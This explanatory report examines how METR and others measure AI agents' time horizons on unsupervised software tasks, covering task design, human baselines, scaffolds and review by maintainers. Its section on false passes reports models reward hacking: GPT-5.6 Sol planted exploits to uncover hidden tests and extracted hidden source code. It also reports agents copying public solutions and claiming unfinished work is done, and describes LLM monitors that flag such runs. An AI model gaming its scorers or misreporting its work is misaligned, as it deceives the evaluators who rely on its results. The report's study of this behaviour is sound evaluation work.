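# Measuring and forecasting the size of software projects that AI agents can complete unsupervised

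## What it means for an agent to finish a large software task unsupervised

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 AI agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. According to his account, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, after two weeks the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, the core of a widely used operating system.

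Researchers who track AI progress want to compare software projects with each other, and this year's agents with last year's, so most of them express the size of a task as the time a skilled person would need to do it. They then ask how large a task an agent can complete with no human help between the instructions and the delivered result, how fast that size is growing, and when agents will be able to complete a project of a given size.

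Every agent contains a language model. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text and code, and it responds to text with more text, in fragments of a word or so that engineers call tokens. A model alone can only reply. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools: it issues a command to edit a file or run a program, sees the result, and issues another. The scaffold is the software around the model that keeps the loop going and supplies tools, memory and instructions, and it sometimes coordinates several copies of the model as well. (Many engineers say "harness" instead. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the software that runs a test and grades the output, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is a glossary that grew out of the muddle.)

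A test result reflects both the model and its scaffold, because the scaffold can change the result considerably. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a summary of an Anthropic engineering post, a single prompt to Claude produced a decent prototype in 20 minutes for $9. The same prompt in a three-agent scaffold produced a working program in six hours for $200.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks, and it has no particular relation to 60% on another benchmark, so a unit of task size is useful.

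### Units of size

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, and they give some idea of how much text people will have to maintain. But agents write more code than they need to. Carlini found that code from language models often re-implements existing functions, and he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Line counts also don't reflect difficulty, since a day spent looking for a fault can end in a one-line change. Converting a line count into human effort requires further assumptions about how fast people write that kind of code.

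Buyers care about cost. The compiler cost just under $20,000, for 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which a manager can compare with a salary. But cost is a poor measure of the task, because it changes with token prices and rises when someone picks a more elaborate scaffold. The price people pay for the work itself looks more promising, but in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real payouts totaling over $1 million, a job's payout did not correlate with a model's success rate on it. A main author of the time-horizon method notes this in a piece on the method's limits for METR (2026), and adds that he still doesn't know why. The result also casts some doubt on human time as a measure, since a job's price ought to track the hours it takes.

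An agent's running time matters to anyone deciding how often to check on it, but it is very easy to inflate. Carlini's scaffold, for example, was a loop that opened a new session whenever the last one ended, with no stopping point. Running time is also ambiguous when several agents work in parallel. Carlini's project took two calendar weeks, or up to 32 agent-weeks if all 16 agents worked throughout.

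The calendar time of a human team has a similar problem. Five people working for six months and thirty people working for one month both put in thirty person-months (a person-month is the work one person does in a month, about 167 hours), yet few managers would expect the second team to deliver the same program, because some work can't be divided. When Carlini's 16 agents reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes until he found a way to split the job.

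The standard definition of human time counts the hours one skilled person would need, so a task's measured size doesn't depend on how many people would staff it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests what AI models can do and what risks follow, set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, building on an earlier suggestion by the researcher Richard Ngo. They argued that models max out each benchmark faster than the last, which leaves no common scale for comparing a weak model from 2019 with a strong one from 2025, and they used human time as that scale. For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up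 a trading simulator, with a target of thirty times the original speed, takes eight hours.

Human time is useful as a common scale partly because it tracks what agents find hard. When Kwa and colleagues compared models' success rates with the logarithm of human time, human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation. One possible reason, given in METR's plain-language announcement of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge any single step needs. Tasks that take a person longer usually have more steps. A softer argument for the scale is that people understand hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) rates the approach the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she discloses that she works at METR.

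One objection to measuring a task by how long it takes a person is that people work at different speeds. On a small set of jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3.

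Equal steps in human time also don't mean equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units like those of the Celsius scale. If he is right, exponential growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete doesn't show how much better the agents have become.

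Measurement is least reliable for large projects. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its tests; the other times are estimates. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results that this suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, about a tenth of a person-month. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Nobody timed a person writing a compiler to the same specification as the AI-written one. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and, according to Willison, called it a competent textbook implementation, something like what a strong undergraduate team might build. His comparison doesn't tell us how many hours that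 team would need.

These faults matter much more for some uses of the unit than for others. An error that multiplies every model's figure by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, and in ErnestScribbler's variations the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the same error is serious for someone who wants to know whether a particular agent can do a particular 12-hour job.

### Running time, difficulty and the share of a job

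METR's headline figure is the time horizon, which is the human completion time at which a curve fitted to an agent's results predicts a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. It describes how hard a task is, measured in human hours. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone, an interpretation METR rejects in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models appear. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, mostly because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up.

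The two figures are far apart for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the compiler. Cotra reports that METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, while Carlini kept copies of it running for two weeks. The two figures are compatible because his project consisted of nearly 2,000 sessions, and in each one the model started afresh and used progress files and failing tests to work out where the project stood.

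Many small tasks don't add up to a large one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one without talking to each other. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the previous attempts can understand. Whether most real projects are like this is an open question, and the answer affects how much a short horizon limits what agents can build.

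According to METR, an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can take over a day of somebody's job. The horizon measures what a newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the code, could do in eight hours, and an experienced employee gets through far more than that in a day. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other kinds of work can be very different. For example, METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer visually. Finally, the tasks come with clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, while most jobs involve other people and results that someone has to judge.

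A 50% chance of success is also too low a standard for delegating some work, which is worth automating only at 98% or better, especially where errors are harmful and hard to spot. Doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because an agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. In late 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including two that top its general index of AI capability, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

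### Degrees of "finished" and "unsupervised"

An agent can say it has finished when it hasn't. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Before people can rely on a program, it may have to pass the tests the agent could see, then hidden tests, then review by an experienced programmer who agrees to maintain it, and then some months of real use. METR found that agents' performance falls substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring alone. Carlini warns, about his own project, that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. His compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites but still needed parts of GCC, an established compiler, to produce a working Linux system.

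The meaning of "unsupervised" varies just as much. InfoQ's trade-press report *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is right to include "Almost" in its title, because people did contribute to the project. Four questions help show how much people contributed, and the answers differ between a METR test and the compiler.

| Question | A METR test task | Carlini's compiler |
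|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the specification? | The task's designers, with clear success criteria | Carlini, who set the goals and a few design choices |
| Who supplied the tests? | The task's designers, as scoring code | Carlini, who collected existing test suites and added his own checks |
| Who stepped in? | Nobody, while the agent works | Carlini, who changed the tests and set-up when agents went wrong |
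| Who accepted the result? | The scoring code, with people checking suspicious runs | Carlini, who published a list of what was missing |

Most of the argument about large demonstrations starts with the third row. Carlini let the agents decide what to work on, but he watched for mistakes and designed new tests in response. He says most of his effort went into this testing environment. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, he built a test that used GCC to find which files their compiler was getting wrong. This is supervision in some sense, though much less close than a programmer approving every edit. The agents also benefited from having a working compiler to check against, which a team building a new kind of product would not have.

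For very long tasks, the meaning of a time horizon starts to depend on how much human feedback the agent gets. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but none of METR's tasks includes a conversation with a human. METR therefore says there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole project with none.

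### METR and the people who use its figures

Donations fund METR. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to models and free tokens. It also assists the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. These relationships create obvious tensions, which METR tries to address by disclosing them. For example, its November 2026 summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a note that the agreement was unpaid, and that METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

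Many AI developers have committed to basing their safety precautions on what their models can do, so they need ways to measure it. One capability they watch is the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of other capabilities. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate that research fully, though it had some uncertainty. People outside these companies also use such measurements. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart of time horizons as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large survey of the science of AI risk, and mentions researchers who use the chart to forecast capabilities or work out economic effects.

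The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Naam (2026) replied sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing estimated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work with AI. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam's METR figures were inferred from models' scores on a different index, so the exact ratios deserve some suspicion. Even a much smaller gap would matter for staffing plans or safety rules based on METR's chart.

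## Choosing the tasks and timing people on them

A time horizon is only as reliable as the tasks and human completion times used to calculate it. METR has used three versions of its task suite: the original from March 2025, an expansion in January 2026 called Time Horizon 1.1, and TH2, a set with much longer tasks that it reported in November 2026. Critics have examined the earlier versions closely.

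### Writing tasks and scorers

The first step in building a task suite is choosing a kind of work. METR wanted tasks that require the skills of researchers and software engineers, and another kind of work could have given a very different time horizon. According to METR's January 2026 piece on the method's limits, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes.

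The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, which Kwa and colleagues took from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | How METR timed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors worked until they reached a target score or gave up |
| RE-Bench, research engineering problems in machine learning | 7 | 8 hours each | Contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could |
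| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), single-step tasks | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR's own staff answered in a purpose-built web app |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which is too long to measure early models such as GPT-2. One SWAA task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the right answer is credentials.txt. A mid-range HCAST task, which takes a person nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks is to improve the prompts and scaffold for GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, so that it solves as many competition programming problems in Rust as possible. The score is the percentage it solves of 175 problems held back for scoring.

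An HCAST task consists of instructions (from one sentence to a few paragraphs), some starter files, and a scoring function. It has to be self-contained, because neither the person nor the agent can ask a colleague how things work. This rules out most of the work in the middle of a real project, which depends on knowledge that doesn't fit into a page of instructions. For example, the maintainer of a program can often guess the cause of a new bug from previous ones, and knows whether the organization would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR also had someone complete every task at least once to make sure it was possible, although many of those attempts were too informal to count as baselines.

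A piece of code called the scorer gives each attempt a mark between 0 and 1. Where partial marks are possible, the designers set a threshold for success, which in HCAST is also the target given to the human contractors. Automatic scoring restricts the choice of tasks, since the answer has to be in a format that code can check, and this leaves less room for judgment. The tasks also mostly lack other difficulties of real work. Few of them limit resources tightly, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. METR avoided tasks with these difficulties partly because they would have made timing people more expensive.

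Task descriptions and scoring functions also need maintenance. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, usually because the description had confused people, the scoring function had errors, or it was easy to get credit without doing the work.

### Recruiting people and combining their times

The contractors were professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, citing the HCAST paper in *Against the METR graph*, reports that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks and that 140 people made 563 attempts. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. On HCAST, they worked without AI tools in the same environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

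RE-Bench's eight hours are a time limit that METR set, not a measurement of how long people needed. METR set the threshold for an agent's success at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold.

METR collected more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 did, and how to treat the failed attempts is one of the method's more important choices.

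METR drops them. It then combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* times together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours:

human time = (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4 hours

The ordinary average would be 4.7 hours, because the slowest person pulls it up. METR prefers the geometric mean because people's times are roughly log-normal, so taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. The geometric mean also predicts agents' success better. Ordinary averages would make METR's times about 25% longer.

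Now suppose a fourth person gives up after 8 hours. METR's figure stays at 4 hours, even though the failed attempt shows that this person would have needed more than 8. Even counting the attempt as exactly 8 hours would raise the geometric mean to 4.8 hours. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data in which some people never finish, would give a still higher estimate.

METR left failures out because many people seem to have failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as getting bored, being interrupted or lacking the right expertise. The pay scheme also made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up, and move on to a more promising task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors by the same method they use for models. They got about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task, and they consider this figure artificially low.

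Still, dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, and the effect is probably largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler estimated that counting the failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28 to 47%, because the tasks they completed then count as longer. METR agrees about the direction of the error.

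### Where nobody has a usable time

Some tasks have no successful baselines, or too few to trust. In 2025, METR's researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks from informal test runs and the times of similar tasks. The share of tasks with estimated times is much larger in Time Horizon 1.1, where Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, rely on an expert's estimate.

The expansion explains part of the increase. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that it had left out of the original suite and that had since passed its quality checks. This raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these with a measured human time fell from six to five. The other 26 have only estimated times, and these longest tasks matter most for measuring the best agents.

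It isn't clear how good the estimates are. Barry, who has worked on METR's statistics, recalls hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. This is a second-hand recollection in a comment thread, but if it is about right, a task that METR lists at 12 hours could easily take 4 hours or 36.

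METR replies that random errors of this kind mostly cancel out, which is a good answer for the trend since 2019. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a lot of noise would not change the estimated long-run growth rate much, and adding random errors to the human times had little effect on the results.

The answer works less well for recent years. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

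Changing the mix of tasks also changes the results. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new suite and to random variation between runs. It had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks, and thinks they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The added long tasks reduced the uncertainty in the estimates for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

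### Slow newcomers and a small sample

Witkin thinks METR's human times are bad enough to make the whole graph worthless. Much of his case comes from METR's own appendices. In one test on METR's code, a contractor took 81 minutes to fix a problem that a maintainer fixed in 5. A harder problem took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes. METR's staff also watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

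METR accepts that top engineers would be faster. It argues that choosing whom to time always involves judgment, and that consistency matters most. This is reasonable as long as readers remember that the hours show how long a newcomer takes.

Witkin also objects to hourly pay, because people who worked more slowly earned more. If a task takes people five hours on average, a contractor on $80 an hour who completes it gets a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average, or $200, and the fastest person gets another $400. Someone with no hope of being fastest can earn $80 more by taking an extra hour, and still get the $200. METR's January piece doesn't discuss this. METR had earlier worried that the pay scheme made people give up too soon. Both effects could be real, since they would act on different people. Timing a few of the same tasks again for a flat fee would show how much the hourly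 pay matters.

Witkin's complaint about the error bars is easier to check. METR's confidence intervals account for variation in the choice of tasks and runs, but METR treats the human times as exact. With only about three successful baselines per task, Witkin expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals for models' time horizons widened by a modest 14%. That figure covers only random error, and excludes the 2.3-fold shift that would result if the contractors as a group were unusually slow or fast.

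Misjudging every task's length by the same factor would not change the estimated growth rate, but Witkin argues that METR's errors are larger for longer tasks. A specialist can't answer a three-second question much faster than anyone else, but might finish a five-hour task in one hour. Growth from a one-minute horizon to a five-hour one takes 8.2 doublings. If the five-hour tasks really take one hour, the same progress is only 5.9 doublings, and each doubling took about 40% longer than METR estimated.

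Other errors would have the opposite effect. Dropping failed attempts makes long tasks look too short, so correcting for this could raise the estimated growth rate. The same would be true if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that can't be tested with the public data, and has asked METR for the data to check it. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by at most 10%, and Witkin has shown only that a larger error is possible.

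### Tasks that developers can train for

Only 14 tasks in the 2025 suite took people between one and four hours, and the best models' time horizons moved through this range that year. The HCAST paper describes the topics of its tasks, and many in this range are cybersecurity puzzles or exercises in training machine learning models. A developer could buy or generate practice problems of the same types, and succeeding on one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's time horizon. This could happen even if the developer wasn't thinking of METR's test, because AI companies want to improve these skills anyway.

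Some models may have seen the answers. Witkin reports that about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. He matched 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in the 2025 suite to the descriptions in the HCAST paper. Of those 35 groups, 11 have public solutions and another 10 have public tasks but no public solutions. Models therefore had the opportunity to memorize answers, but these counts don't show how much their scores gained from it.

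METR keeps most of its task material private to make it less likely that developers train models on it. But it concedes that developers train models heavily on problems a program can grade, and that any task with an automatic scorer could become one of those problems. To avoid overstating what agents can do in real work, METR would have to write gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use in training, which it says is hard. It may also understate what agents can do, because it mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. METR says it has few tasks because it chose quality over quantity, and that this was fine at first but became a problem as models began to complete the tasks that take people two hours or more.

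The tasks may also not resemble real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks longer than a minute on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Witkin points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. METR replies that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but had been improving at a similar rate on both. If so, messiness lowers the time horizon without necessarily slowing its growth. But even the messier tasks are scored automatically, so this comparison can't show whether the same is true of work that needs a human judge.

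### Moving to much longer tasks

METR (2026) wrote in a February 2026 progress report that most of its original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues reported on the new suite, TH2, that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some more open-ended ones. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored, and to rate philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often skeptical of claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

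Very long tasks are expensive to time. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid people for HCAST, one full attempt at a 200-hour task (1.2 person-months) would cost $10,000 to $20,000 before bonuses. If half of all attempts fail, as they did on the longer tasks in 2025, three successful baselines for that one task would take about six attempts and could cost $60,000 to $120,000. All the hours that METR timed for its 2025 paper would cover fewer than 13 such attempts.

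## Running the agents and deciding whether they succeeded

Once the tasks and human times are in place, evaluators measure how often an agent succeeds on each task. According to METR, this typically takes at least one to two weeks for each new model. The runs should take only about a day, but the software that runs them breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check the results.

### Choosing a scaffold

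METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, separate from the ones it uses for the final result. Its staff use the practice tasks to learn how the model behaves, choose a scaffold, and fix anything that makes the model fail for irrelevant reasons. Doing this on the final tasks would tune the scaffold to the test and make the result too high.

METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct adds very little to the basic loop that every agent runs in. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

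Skeptics have asked whether agents would have much longer horizons in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. METR (2026) tested this in February and found no clear difference from ReAct and Triframe. It used bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data to see how much it depends on chance. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what you'd expect if the two were equally good. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of them, so Codex may have been worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

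One likely reason is that programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes, which nobody does in a test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to answer. One task limited the number of queries to a function, and in several runs Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries on a script that never printed the answers.

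The difference was much larger for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In November 2025, METR estimated that this model had a horizon of under an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical. Better scaffolds than these may also exist. The researcher who made the February comparison thought that prompts urging agents not to give up early could help moderately. Kwa and colleagues had earlier read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model abandoned the task too soon in 16 of them.

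### Setting limits and repeating runs

Every run has a limit on tokens and time. If the limit is too low, some runs that would have succeeded are cut off and counted as failures. To check for this, METR recalculates the horizon as if the token limit had been lower, counting every run that was still going at the lower limit as a failure. If the horizon is still rising as the lower limit approaches the real one, the agent may have needed more tokens.

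Opus 4.5 in Claude Code showed some sign of this with 8 million tokens, so METR's researcher repeated the test with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

These checks cover only tasks that take people hours or less. While writing their compiler, Carlini's agents produced 140 million output tokens, more than four times the larger of these budgets. A token limit that is ample for an eight-hour task could be far too low for a project of several person-months.

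An agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in all. (In the 2025 paper it was about eight times.) Suppose an agent's true chance of success on a task is 50%. A single run can only give 0% or 100%. The average of six runs will typically be off by about 20 percentage points:

typical error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6) ≈ 0.20

With eight runs, the typical error is still 18 points. More runs also can't make up for having few tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. We would learn very little about how it would do on a different two-hour task from a hundred more runs of one it always completes.

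METR averages the runs rather than taking the best one. It once calculated a horizon for an imaginary agent that matched whichever real agent did best on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. Trying many agents and reporting only the best attempt at each task will similarly inflate the result.

### Finding false passes

A scorer checks only part of what the designers wanted, so an agent can sometimes satisfy it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. METR (2026) defines it as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR found several cases when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden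 source code that described the expected answer.

An agent can get a false pass without an exploit, by finding an existing solution. The tests for METR's *Research Update* (2025) used public code, and agents several times found the original programmer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs.

Reading 1,000 runs in full would take too long, so METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious ones. It adds some that its staff notice and has several people review them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5, which flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers decided that 14 of those were real cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of the cheating in a collection of cases that people had already noticed, but it may do worse on new methods.

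METR normally marks cheating as failure. The 14 runs were fewer than 4% of those checked, but rescoring them as failures cut the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. A false pass on one of the suite's few long tasks raises the horizon a lot because it counts as success at a length where the agent usually fails.

By June 2026 cheating had become a much worse problem. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct, and the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs where it cheated.

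| How METR counts cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 2 hours 45 minutes | about 11.3 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | not published | 71 hours |
| As success | about 3 hours 48 minutes | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes treats skill at exploiting a scorer as skill at the task. Counting them as failures makes sense for someone deciding whether to give the model work, because the model didn't do what the instructions required. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. METR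 also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Scorers can also reject correct work. In the February comparison of scaffolds, METR found that its scoring code had failed some right answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them. METR also read failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Without these tasks, the model's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.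 METR warns that this check is very biased because METR looked for broken tasks only among the failures. If METR had dropped the seven tasks and also counted cheating as success, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure.

Benchmarks that reuse tests from open-source projects have a similar problem. OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to check one change, so the tests can reject a different solution that also works.

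### Asking people who maintain the code

METR has people score a few very long tasks. Two of these are writing a program that tells you when and where to stargaze and writing a text-based adventure game, and METR estimates that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, but one of its stargazing programs was notably closer to working than GPT-5's, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

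People can also judge whether code that passes its tests is good enough to keep. For its 2025 *Research Update*, METR took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, that had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in ReAct without seeing the tests, and passed 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' official code.

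Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar faults, and one got the core of the task wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers took for a whole task.

Four passing attempts are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the reviewers weren't the people who would maintain the code. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study that recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. An agent succeeds on this benchmark if its patch (its proposed change to the code) passes a set of automated tests.

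The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 problems. Most of the patches had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from a model. It asked them to review the code as they normally would and either accept it or request changes.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%.

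Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Projects may have different standards, but pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so the difference could also come from the individual reviewers.

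Some patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches had only code quality problems. This improvement would be clear in the test results but barely visible in a count of accepted patches.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests, and about 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench problems don't vary much in length, but METR is confident that the gap is large. It is much less sure whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included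 only models that were the best available at release.

An agent whose patch was rejected might still have been able to write an acceptable one. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review, and the 47 human patches were versions that the projects had already approved. With a short comment from a maintainer, or better instructions at the start, the agents might have fixed or avoided many of the style problems. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

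A single attempt is still the right thing to measure for unsupervised work, because a maintainer who sends a patch back with comments is supervising. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. But the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, which made the reviews less realistic.

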